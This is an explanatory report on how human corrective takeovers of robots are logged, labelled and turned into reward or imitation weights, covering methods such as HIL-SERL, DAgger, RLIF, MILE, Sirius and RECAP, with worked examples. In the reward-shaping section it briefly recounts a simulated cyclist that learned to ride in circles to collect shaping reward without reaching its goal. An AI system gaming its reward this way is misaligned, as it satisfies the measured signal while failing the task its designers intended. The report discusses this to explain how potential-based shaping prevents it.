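# Learning from corrective takeovers: how human interventions are labelled and turned into reward in robot learning

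## What a takeover records

In learning from corrective takeovers, a person watches a robot attempt a task, takes control when the attempt goes wrong, steers the robot out of trouble and hands control back. Engineers then use the record of the attempt to improve the program that drives the robot. They like the approach because a robot trained only on demonstrations tends to fail in situations the demonstrations did not contain, and a person watching can usually see the failure coming.

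Before the record of a takeover can be used for training, someone has to decide whether the robot should copy, avoid or ignore each step in it. The methods in this field differ largely in how that decision is made.

In this report, the supervisor is the person who can override the robot, though many experiments use a simulated stand-in. The learner is the robot's policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. A takeover is a stretch of an attempt in which the supervisor overrides the learner, and the actions the supervisor takes during it are the correction.

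### A training session

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe a complete session with their system, HIL-SERL. One of the system's tasks is to push a memory card into its slot on a motherboard. The operator first drives the robot by hand for about five minutes to collect examples, typically 200 successes and 1,000 failures, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier then supplies the task reward, which is positive when the card is in the slot and zero otherwise. Next, the operator records 20 to 30 complete demonstrations.

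Then the learner starts to act. The operator watches with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls the arm's motion. If the robot gets stuck, or heads for a position it cannot get out of, the operator moves the knob, and the robot executes the operator's action instead of the learner's. Control can change hands several times in one attempt. Meanwhile, a second process keeps updating the learner on the accumulated data and sends the new version to the robot. Takeovers are frequent at first and become rarer as the learner improves. On the memory-card task, the learner reached 100% success after an hour and a half of training, compared with 29% for a policy trained by imitation alone.

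*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a gear-insertion task in which the person takes over when the gear sticks and hands back control simply by no longer moving the SpaceMouse.

HIL-SERL keeps two stores of data, one for demonstrations and one for everything that happens during training. Corrections go into both, while the learner's own steps go only into the second. Every training batch draws half its data from each store, so corrections have more influence than their number alone would give them. The way the data is stored and sampled already amounts to a judgement about what a takeover means.

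### What the log holds

Robot learning systems divide each attempt at a task into transitions. A transition covers one time step and consists of a state (camera images, the position of the arm, whether the gripper is open), an action, and the state that follows. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control.

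For each transition, a full log holds the state, the action the robot executed, and a mark for who produced that action. The marks also show when control changed and which steps the supervisor watched without intervening. *Training in Deployment* (2026) organises its training scheme around the source of each action rather than learned values or reward labels. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that steps without a takeover also carry feedback, which methods that keep only the corrections discard.

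A takeover can also record the rejected action, which the learner proposed in a state where the supervisor acted instead, though many systems do not use it. Recording it requires the learner to keep running while the supervisor is in control. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, store both the learner's and the supervisor's actions for every step under human control. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, also show the proposals to the supervisor. Their policy runs in what they call shadow mode during a takeover, and a headset draws the path that the arm would take. Each proposal is a chunk of 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of motion, and a new one appears every half second. The system pairs a rejected chunk with the 30 actions that the robot executed from the same state, some of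 which may be the learner's own if the supervisor let go before they ran out. The proposal on display when the supervisor lets go counts as accepted, so the system leaves it out of the rejected chunks.

The simplest summary of a log is the takeover rate, the share of steps that the supervisor controls. *ReF-HIL* (2026) computes it for each attempt and then averages the results. The rate differs from the number of takeovers because takeovers vary in length. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, one method had 36 takeovers and another had 17. The human controlled 25.2% of steps under the first method and 18.1% under the second, where takeovers were longer.

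The later arithmetic uses an invented log of a robot trying to put a peg into a hole. The attempt lasts ten transitions, numbered 0 to 9, and transition t leads from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁.

| Transition | In control | What happens | Rejected action | Task reward | Return from here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | robot | approaches the hole | none | 0 | 0.39 |
| 1 | robot | approaches the hole | none | 0 | 0.43 |
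| 2 | robot | drifts off | none | 0 | 0.48 |
| 3 | robot | drifts further | none | 0 | 0.53 |
| 4 | human | steers back | recorded | 0 | 0.59 |
| 5 | human | steers back | recorded | 0 | 0.66 |
| 6 | human | lines up the peg | recorded | 0 | 0.73 |
| 7 | robot | resumes | none | 0 | 0.81 |
| 8 | robot | lowers the peg | none | 0 | 0.90 |
| 9 | robot | peg goes in | none | 1 | 1.00 |

Control changes at s₄ and again at s₇, and the takeover rate is 30%. The last column uses discounting, which is explained below.

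### Two policies in one record

Neither the learner nor the supervisor produced this log alone. Write π_r for the learner's policy, π_h for the human's, and g for the probability that the supervisor is in control, given what has happened recently. The policy that generated the data is then a mixture:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − g) · π_r(a | s) + g · π_h(a | s)

Teegavarapu and colleagues write it in this form. Peng and colleagues use a stricter version in which g is either 0 or 1 and depends on the state and on the action the learner is about to take. The robot executes the human's action during a takeover and the learner's action otherwise. Some interfaces do not switch cleanly between the two. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a system for robot hands that blends the operator's input with the policy's command, using adjustable weights, and records the blend as the correction, so the recorded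 action cannot be attributed to the human or the policy alone.

The robot can follow only one course of action, whatever the interface. At s₄ the learner proposed an action, but the human executed a different one, which led to s₅. The learner's action might have jammed the peg against the rim, or it might have brought the peg back on course a little more slowly. The log doesn't show which would have happened, and Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can sensibly run the rejected action on real equipment to find out, since it may be dangerous. The only evidence about that action is the supervisor's judgement that it should not happen.

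### Reward, value and the critic

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A reward is a number attached to each transition. A discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. The return is the sum of discounted rewards from a given point onward. With γ = 0.9, the single reward at transition 9 adds 0.9⁶, or about 0.53, to the return from transition 3. The last column of the table is calculated this way.

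The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from following a policy from that state onward. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and following the policy afterwards. The critic is a learned function that estimates Q. The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state.

A critic can learn before an attempt ends. The temporal-difference update moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state, and a′ the action that the policy would take there. These updates carry information about success backwards through the log, one transition at a time. A rejected action has no s′, so training the critic to rate rejected actions requires another source for the rating.

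Takeovers also complicate the ratings that the update computes. The return of 0.53 at transition 3 comes from a bad action followed by a rescue, so it is weak evidence of how the learner would have done alone. In principle the update accounts for this, because a′ is the learner's action and not the human's. But the log records only what the human's action led to at s₄, so the critic has to estimate the value of the learner's action there. If the estimate is too high, the update carries the error back to transition 3. This may partly explain why Luo and colleagues, in the HIL-SERL work, advise operators against repeatedly giving long corrections that lead to task success, because the critic then overestimates values and training becomes unstable, especially early on.

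### Copying an expert, and DAgger

Imitation learning uses no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, states and actions are collected from an expert, and the policy is trained to predict the action from the state, as one would train any classifier. However, the policy's own actions determine which states it sees next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard account of this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. Its first error can come at any of T steps and can lead it to states the expert never visited, where it may keep erring until the end. The expected number of mistakes can therefore reach T²ε. For ten steps and an error rate of 1%, that is one mistake per attempt, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent.

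In one experiment, a program learned to steer a kart on a floating race track by copying a human expert. Extra laps by the expert did not help the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. In another experiment, the expert in a Mario game always jumped over obstacles from a good distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do when it was right up against one.

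Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It begins with a policy trained on expert data. In each round, the current policy runs, the expert labels every state it visited with the right action, and a new policy trains on these pairs and all the earlier ones. In some versions the expert also executes some of the actions, chosen at random regardless of whether the learner is about to make a mistake. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track.

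With enough rounds, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by about uTε, plus a constant. T is the number of steps, ε is the error on states from the learner's own runs, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra penalty grows in proportion to T. If one slip ruins the attempt, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than that of cloning. A supervisor who takes over makes much the same assumption, that the attempt can still be saved.

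Later theory has qualified the contrast between T² and T. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) examines whether the gap is fundamental. For discrete actions, changing the loss function may be enough to remove cloning's penalty for long tasks, according to the survey of results in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). But robots mostly have continuous actions, and for these *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, however long the demonstrations are. The case for collecting data in the learner's own states therefore still holds for robots.

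DAgger asks an expert for the right action at every step, which Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, call unnatural for driving and manipulation tasks. They note that variants such as HG-DAgger let the person take control instead. The expert's actions then cover only the steps under human control, which are transitions 4 to 6 in the example, whereas DAgger would have expert actions for all ten. But the log also records when the person decided to step in, which DAgger's data do not.

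### Adding to the reward

That moment can be turned into extra reward. Adding a term F to the task reward R to speed up learning is called reward shaping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the agent as training on R + F while R alone remains the measure of performance. An agent can therefore score well on R + F but poorly on R. In a well-known case from 1998, a simulated cyclist earned shaping reward for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

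Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each transition. The best policy then stays the same. To see why, give s₇ in the example a potential of 1 and every other state 0. Transition 6 arrives at s₇ and earns 0.9. Transition 7 leaves it and pays 1, which from the standpoint of transition 6 is worth 0.9, so the detour earns nothing on balance. Over a whole attempt every intermediate term cancels in this way and only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that Φ is zero where the attempt ends. That amount is the same for every policy, so it cannot change their order. A flat bonus of 0.9 for reaching s₇, with no charge for leaving, would pay out on every visit and bring back the circling cyclist.

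The theorem's converse is that an added reward of any other form may change which policy is best, unless one knows more about the task. A reward that depends on who held the controls need not be a difference of potentials, so the theorem does not guarantee that adding it leaves the best policy unchanged.

### What a label may express

An intervention label is a reward, value, weight or tag that a step receives because of who controlled the robot or how close the step was to a takeover. The label can express one of three things.

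A takeover may mean that the step just before it was bad. In RLIF, Luo and colleagues give that transition −1 and the rest 0, so in the example transition 3 gets the −1. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) summarises the rule used in Expert Intervention Learning, an older driving method, as marking states bad from shortly before the takeover until shortly before the expert returns control. Those states could include transition 2, and they also include most of the correction.

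A takeover may mean that the human's action was better than the robot's. This label needs the rejected action, so it is available only for transitions 4 to 6. It ranks two actions in one state, and both may be poor.

The absence of a takeover may instead mean that the behaviour was acceptable. Peng and colleagues interpret steps without a takeover as agreeing with what the human wants. That seems fair for transitions 0, 1 and 7 to 9. But the robot was already drifting at transition 2, and the supervisor did not step in until s₄, so on a strict reading of the rule the drift counts as acceptable too.

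## When people take over and how good their corrections are

Whether the drift at transition 2 was acceptable depends on why the supervisor waited until s₄. The supervisor may have thought the drift was harmless, reacted slowly, or wanted to see whether the robot would recover. A takeover rule models the decision to take control as a probability that depends on the state, the robot's action or the recent history. Researchers write such rules mainly to build simulated supervisors, because experiments with real people are slow and expensive. But every intervention label relies on a takeover rule, even if the rule is never stated. For instance, penalizing the step before a takeover makes sense only if people tend to take over right after bad steps.

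### Comparing two actions

Most of the experiments on RLIF, which gives that kind of penalty, used a simulated supervisor who compares the robot's action with an expert's. Luo and colleagues define the rule like this:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_expert) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Q_ref is a critic that represents the supervisor's judgement, and δ is the gap in value the supervisor will tolerate. Luo and colleagues set β to about 0.95, so the supervisor lets one in twenty bad actions pass and interrupts one in twenty acceptable ones. In their experiments, a ratio was more effective than a fixed gap, with the supervisor likely to step in when the robot's value is below 97% of the expert's. On a task with a single reward at the end and a discount of 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value by about 1%, so this supervisor would tolerate a delay of about three steps.

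People can often see that a robot is going wrong without being able to do the task well, so the critic who decides when to intervene can be better than the expert whose actions correct the robot. On a simulated walking task, Luo and colleagues used an expert that scored only about 20% of the reference score. RLIF reached 103% of the reference score with a good critic, but only 67% with a mediocre critic and 34% with a poor one.

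The rule requires the supervisor to know the robot's next action before the robot executes it, and to judge that action without considering what the robot has done in the past few seconds. Both requirements seem unrealistic, and MILE drops the first.

### Predicting what the robot will do

In MILE, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people act on a mental model of the robot, meaning their expectation of what it will do in a given state. If a is the action the person would take, and a′ is an action the person expects from the robot, then

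P(takeover | s, a) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

E[…] is the average over the actions the person expects, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability (0 becomes 0.5, and −1 becomes 0.16). Statisticians call this a probit model. The person steps in when their own action seems better than the robot's by enough to justify the effort. For example, Korkmaz and Bıyık describe a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to intervene if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. Averaging the formula over the actions the person might take gives the probability of a takeover in state s.

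MILE also trains the robot through this model, and for that it has to get rid of Q, which nobody has measured. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Under that assumption a difference in value equals a difference in log-probability:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) = ln π_h(a | s) − ln π_h(a′ | s)

The formula now contains only the person's policy π_h and the mental model. MILE substitutes the policy it is training for π_h, represents the mental model with a second neural network, and trains both to fit the log. For continuous actions, half of the loss measures how well the model predicts whether a takeover happened at each step. The other half measures how likely the human's corrections are under the policy. The second half uses only steps under human control, but the first uses every step, so MILE also learns from steps where the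 person did not take over.

Suppose that near the hole the policy in training gives "steer left" a probability of 0.8 and "go straight" 0.2. The mental model predicts that the robot will go straight, and c is 1. A person who would steer left takes over with probability Φ(ln 0.8 − ln 0.2 − 1), or 0.65, and a person who would go straight takes over with probability Φ(−1), or 0.16. Weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives a predicted takeover probability of 0.55. If no takeover was logged, the loss for this step is −ln 0.45, or 0.80. A policy that split its probability evenly between the two actions would have given a takeover probability of 0.16 and a loss of only 0.17. Training therefore shifts the policy towards going straight, which the supervisor evidently found acceptable. The shift is weak where the disagreement is small compared with c, because the model assigns a low probability to takeovers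 over small disagreements.

In practice, c is more a tuning parameter than a measure of effort, because log-probabilities of continuous actions differ in scale from task to task. Korkmaz and Bıyık used values of c from 3 to 150 and also adjusted the spread of the normal distribution.

MILE was tested on a lunar-lander game and three simulated arm tasks. It came first or tied for first on all four, using data from 15 attempts at each arm task, while competing methods were trained until they had received as many takeovers. In another experiment, on two of the arm tasks, the policy was retrained after every attempt. It matched the expert that supplied the corrections within ten rounds and then surpassed it. These results somewhat overstate MILE's performance, because the simulated supervisor used MILE's own rule to decide when to take over.

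The test on a real robot arm avoids that problem. The robot had to put an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box, starting with a policy that still could not do this after training on 120 demonstrations. A person supervised three attempts per round. After four rounds, or 12 attempts, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while the imitation methods given the same kind of data had hardly improved.

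Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task. MILE's model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing "no takeover", which would have been right about 60–70% of the time. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, object that this work never evaluates whether the model reflects how people decide. That is a little harsh given the ten-person study, but the study did not compare the model with any other account of how people decide. Korkmaz and Bıyık name two weaknesses. The model assumes that people have an accurate idea of the robot's policy, and it uses only the current state (in practice, together with the three time steps before it), whereas a person may watch for longer and wait for a failure that can still be put right.

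### Watching for progress

Teegavarapu and colleagues ran their study to find out when people take over. All eight participants had experience of controlling robots remotely. Each supervised the simulated arm on all three tasks from Robomimic, a standard benchmark, while HIL-SERL trained it. The runs contained about 2,000 attempts. Participants watched two camera views and used a SpaceMouse to move the gripper and open or close it, but could not rotate it. The researchers kept the gripper's starting position and the goal the same throughout each task to speed up learning.

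For comparison, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task by reinforcement learning, with reward only for success, and kept its critic Q* and value function V*. They found that the value of the robot's action relative to the best action was nearly the same in states where people took over as in states where they didn't. It should have been lower at takeovers if people react to bad actions, as the value-gap rule assumes. The two kinds of state differed in how V* had changed over the preceding steps. Before takeovers, it had typically levelled off or fallen, and this held for every participant.

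According to the study, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If their instructions gave similar criteria, the result is less surprising than it looks. But single actions still barely distinguish takeovers from other moments, which is a problem for the value-gap rule.

The progress rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose looks back over k steps:

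P(takeover) = p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and p₀ otherwise

They searched for the k and δ that best predicted the participants' takeovers and used one pair, k = 9 and δ = −0.158, for all people and tasks. The two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.38. So the simulated supervisor often takes over even when nothing has gone wrong recently, and a setback only makes a takeover more likely.

Teegavarapu and colleagues describe people as intervening when progress stalls, but because δ is negative, the fitted rule does not trigger when a robot stands still and its change in value is zero. It triggers only when value has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps. If V* is 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, a robot that moved directly away from the goal for nine steps would lose at most 0.09. A loss of more than 0.158 must come from something worse, such as a dropped object or a position from which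 the reference policy itself often fails.

### How good the corrections were

The same critic can rate the corrections. With a single reward of 1 at the end, the value of an action depends only on how long success takes afterwards: Q*(s, a) is about γⁿ, where n is the number of steps to the goal. Taking the logarithm recovers n. Teegavarapu and colleagues divide the n that follows the human's action by the n that follows the best action:

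relative time to goal = log Q*(s, a) / log Q*(s, a*)

Suppose γ = 0.9, as in the peg example, and the best action at s₄ has a value of 0.59, which corresponds to five steps, while the human's action has a value of 0.35, which corresponds to ten. The human's action then scores 2, where 1 is optimal.

Corrections scored 3.16 on average and complete human demonstrations scored 1.91, compared with 1.00 for the reference policy by definition. People were noticeably worse at rescuing the robot than at doing the task from the start, which is plausible, since they have to take over after the robot has got into trouble. The exact averages are less reliable than this comparison. An action that adds two steps scores 3 if the goal is one step away and 1.04 if it is fifty steps away, so a few clumsy movements near the goal can raise the average a lot. The critic may also be less accurate in the awkward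 states where takeovers happen.

A second score covers a whole takeover of k steps, from s_t to s_{t+k}. It is the reduction in the number of steps left, divided by k:

progress = (1/k) · log_γ(V*(s_t) / V*(s_{t+k}))

If V* rises from 0.59 to 0.81 during the three-step takeover in the peg example, the number of steps left falls from five to two and the score is 1, matching the reference policy. If V* reaches only 0.66, four steps are left and the score is one third. In the study, 83.0% of takeover segments scored below 1, and 30.1% scored below 0, meaning the robot ended the segment further from success than it started.

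The score leaves out what the robot would have done if left alone, so it doesn't show that nearly a third of takeovers did harm. A person who stops the gripper from knocking an object off the table may lose progress and still have been right to take over. A direct comparison of the two actions calls for the same caution. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher Q* than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, which is a problem for any label that assumes the human's action is always better. But Q* rates a single action on the assumption that the reference policy acts from then on. The robot would have had to continue alone, and might have followed a decent action with several bad ones.

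Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared the corrections with what the robots eventually learned. In the states where people had been in control, the final policy would generally have taken a different action from the human's, and the critic rated that action at least as highly. The final policies and the people both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, so they had most likely found different ways of doing the task. An object can be gripped from the left or from the right, and a reward for success does not distinguish between the two. A supervisor who can't see which approach the robot is developing may keep steering it towards the other one. This may also explain why some corrections appear clumsy, since the reference policy tends towards one approach too and its critic may rate the alternative lower.

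How much the quality of corrections matters depends on how the training method uses them. When Teegavarapu and colleagues supplied flawless simulated corrections, methods that copy them, such as HG-DAgger, performed about as well as the best methods. As the researchers made the corrections worse, the copying methods fell behind.

### Which rule predicts people best

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested three rules for predicting takeovers, using a set-aside sample of takeovers by real people. One rule predicts takeovers at random, at the same rate that people took over. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted.

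| Takeover rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Progress over nine steps | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Value of the current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The progress rule is the best of the three and about twice as precise as chance. It is still a poor predictor, since more than four in five of its alarms are false and it misses four in ten takeovers. It also had an advantage because it was fitted to people in this study. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held out, so the two may have overlapped.

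Simulated supervisors are used to compare algorithms, and a rule that predicts individual takeovers badly can still be good enough for that. To check this, Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six training methods on two of the simulated tasks, in 48 runs, and ranked the methods by final success rate. They then repeated the ranking with simulated supervisors that followed each of the three rules. The simulated corrections came from a half-trained policy that succeeded 50–70% of the time, to reflect the quality of human corrections.

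With the progress rule, the simulated ranking matched the human ranking exactly (rank correlation 1.0). The other rules agreed less well. HIL-SERL did better when takeovers were random and worse when they depended on the value of the current action, a rule that favoured HG-DAgger. Changing when the simulated supervisor steps in could therefore change which method a researcher concludes is best.

The perfect match is not decisive. Two of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL, the team's own algorithm, which rewards corrected steps. Two others, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time available with real people, so the order between them may not mean much. A ranking also doesn't measure the size of the differences. But the exercise exposes a weakness in how this field tests its methods. RLIF and MILE both did well with simulated supervisors who behaved as the method assumes, and without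 a check against real people, it is hard to know how much of the advantage would remain.

### People adjust to the robot

Studies with more people, and with real robots, also suggest that the current action is not enough to explain a takeover. Wang and colleagues analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people who watched an arm put blocks into holes and pushed it by hand when it went wrong. They trained a neural network to predict the moment of the first correction from seven features of the arm's path, such as direction, smoothness and distance from the goal. It did better than the same network given only a measure of the path's efficiency. They conclude that people respond to the history of the motion, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because both versions of the network had access to that history.

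In most of their tests, predictions improved when they removed the distance to the goal, which seems to count against the progress rule. They suggest that people pay less attention to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. This does not refute the rule, because distance at one moment is not the same as a change in value over nine steps, but it does suggest that people rely on cues the rule leaves out.

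All three rules also treat the supervisor's tolerance as fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, show that it depends on how good the robot is. They told 60 people that a robot arm was learning from their corrections, though it followed paths planned in advance. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 25% of attempts for half of the participants and 75% for the other half. When the arm moved in a direct or easily readable way, people stepped in earlier with the better robot, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and leave it alone for longer. People also corrected 9.8% of the attempts in which the better robot would have succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the worse robot. They missed 11.3% of the worse robot's failures, compared with 2.8% of the better robot's.

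Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and are more lenient with a weak one. Each participant saw only one level of ability, so the study does not show how a person's tolerance changes as a single robot improves. If people also become less tolerant as a robot improves, a drift like the one at transition 2 could pass without a takeover early in training but prompt one later. A fixed labelling scheme would then label the same behaviour as acceptable at first and as a mistake later.

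## Using labels to choose what the robot imitates

The most cautious way to use an intervention label is to leave imitation learning unchanged and use the label to choose which steps the robot copies. The robot still learns from executed actions, and nobody has to quantify how bad a mistake was. The label can serve as a filter that drops some steps, a weight that makes some steps count more, or an extra policy input that identifies the kind of step being copied.

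### Sorting steps by who was in control

HG-DAgger (Kelly et al., 2019) trains the policy only on the original demonstrations and the steps under human control. In the peg example, it discards every transition except 4 to 6. As in DAgger, the policy still sees expert actions in states that the learner reached, but it doesn't learn from the robot's good approach to the hole or its successful insertion.

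Intervention Weighted Regression, from 2020, keeps every step and draws half of each training batch from the steps under human control. Takeovers tend to cluster at the difficult parts of a task, which take up little of the total time, so ordinary sampling would give them little influence. The robot's own steps fill the other half and keep the new policy close to the old one where the old one worked. But these steps include the drift at transitions 2 and 3, so the robot also learns to repeat its mistake.

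Sirius, the system in *Robot Learning on the Job*, tries to remove that flaw. It sorts steps into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, pre-takeover steps and the learner's remaining steps. Each step in class c gets the weight

w(c) = P_target(c) / P_data(c)

where P_data is the class's share of the data and P_target is the share its designers want it to have. Corrections get half of the total and pre-takeover steps get nothing. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the learner's remaining steps take up the rest.

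The table below gives the weights for the ten-step log, scaled to average 1, assuming there are no demonstrations and two steps count as pre-takeover. Corrections make up 0.3 of the log, so giving them half of the total weight means each correction step has a weight of 0.5/0.3, or 1.67.

| Transitions | What happens | HG-DAgger | Intervention Weighted Regression | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | robot approaches the hole | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
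| 2–3 | robot drifts off | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 4–6 | human corrects | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 7–9 | robot finishes the task | 0 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The Sirius weights fit the log best, partly because the example puts the mistake exactly two steps before the takeover. With a window of four steps, Sirius would discard the good approach as well. Each of the three methods gives every correction the same weight, however well the person made it.

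One remedy is to use rules to filter the corrections, as Yu, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did in *Learning from Fleet Experience* when they ran HG-DAgger on a fleet of two-armed robots. Their policy predicts chunks of 30 actions, or one second of motion. They kept a chunk only if the person supplied every action in it and the attempt succeeded. They also skipped the first few chunks of each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the arm. In each training batch, they ignored the samples that the policy fitted worst, though they noted that a large error does not prove the human wrong.

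Across five tasks, average success rose from 36.3% with demonstrations alone to 81.0%. Using data from a single robot could give much worse results than using no corrections. On a stool-assembly task, success fell from 63.3% to 1.7% when the researchers tested the policy on two other robots. They suspect the policy had overfitted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

### RECAP's advantage tag

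The robotics company Physical Intelligence took a different approach with π∗0.6, released in November 2025. π∗0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions. Its training method, RECAP, can train the model to copy every step, good or bad, and uses an extra input to mark which steps are good and which are bad. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method in full in *π∗0.6*.

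A person first marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Every step before the last gets a reward of −1, and the last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded or a large negative number if it failed. Rewards are not discounted, so the return from any point in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left.

A value function then learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. RECAP uses the longest attempt at the task to scale returns to between −1 and 0, and divides that range into 201 bins. The network outputs a probability for each bin, and training raises the probability of the bin that contains the actual return. The value V is the average of the bins, weighted by their probabilities. If the longest attempt lasts ten minutes, each bin covers about three seconds. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a critic rating individual actions could in principle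 do better, but found this version simple and reliable.

The advantage compares what happened over the next N steps with what the value function expected:

A_t = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(s_{t+N}) − V(s_t)

When the model trains on a particular task, N is 50, which is one second of motion. The advantage is positive if the robot made more progress in that second than expected.

A threshold then turns the advantage into a yes or no. Amin and colleagues generally set it so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts counts as positive. They lowered the share to 10% for folding T-shirts and shorts, because demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy and they wanted the model to favour only the fastest stretches.

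Finally, the model receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" after the instruction, and learns to predict the recorded action. The loss is

L = −log π(a | s, instruction) − α · log π(a | s, instruction, tag)

In practice, Amin and colleagues leave the tag out of 30% of the training samples instead of tuning α, so one model learns to act both with and without it. Exact log-probabilities are hard to compute for continuous actions, so they use a flow-matching loss, which trains the model to turn random noise into the recorded action.

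When the robot is working, the tag is always positive. The model then favours actions that tended to earn a positive tag in similar states:

π(a | s, positive) ∝ π(a | s) · P(positive | s, a)

Suppose the peg has jammed. In the data from that state, the robot kept pushing 70% of the time and a human pulled back 30% of the time. If 20% of the pushes and 40% of the pulls were tagged positive, then positive pushes make up 14% of all actions from that state and positive pulls make up 12%. The model would pull back with probability 0.12/0.26, or 46%, instead of 30%. Amin and colleagues can strengthen this effect at run time, but they mostly avoid it because too much makes the robot's movements aggressive.

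Suppose a value function trained on many attempts gives the values below for the ten-step log. To keep the arithmetic simple, N is 1, the values are measured in steps and the threshold is −0.5.

| Transition | In control | V(s_t) | Advantage | Tag from the threshold | Tag in RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | robot | −7, −6 | 0, 0 | positive | positive |
| 2 | robot | −5 | −2 | negative | negative |
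| 3 | robot | −6 | −3 | negative | negative |
| 4 | human | −8 | −1 | negative | positive |
| 5, 6 | human | −8, −5 | 2, 2 | positive | positive |
| 7, 8, 9 | robot | −2, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | positive | positive |

At transition 3 the reward is −1 and the value falls from −6 to −8, so the advantage is −3. RECAP can therefore identify the drift without a fixed pre-takeover window. At transition 4 the human hesitates and makes no progress, so the advantage is −1. RECAP still labels the step positive because a human took it.

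Drift is harder to find in a real log than in this example, because the value function learns from whole attempts, including the rescues. If people rescue most of the attempts that reach s₄, the value of s₄ will hardly drop, and the drift that led there will look harmless. The one-second window can also make drift harder to find. For a step taken half a second before a takeover, the human is in control for half of the window, so a quick start to the rescue makes the mistake look better.

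Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on laundry folding, espresso making and box assembly with two-armed robots. They measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. They started with a model already trained on demonstrations of each task. Adding the robot's own attempts and the corrections to the training data more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Throughput for box assembly fell after one round of data collection but reached about twice its original level after two. The final model succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except varied laundry, where the researchers measured success on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

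Amin and colleagues used no corrections for T-shirts and shorts, yet throughput rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts each. The method can therefore make a robot faster with no human help beyond marking the outcome. They also explain that corrections become hard to give once the robot is nearly as fast as the person supervising it.

### Corrections that always count as good

Amin and colleagues found it useful to label every correction positive, which they say is reasonable if experts always correct well. But they also write that even expert operators "cannot guarantee a consistent quality of interventions". They say corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried, and do little for subtle qualities such as speed. The corrections that Teegavarapu and colleagues measured were also often slower than necessary.

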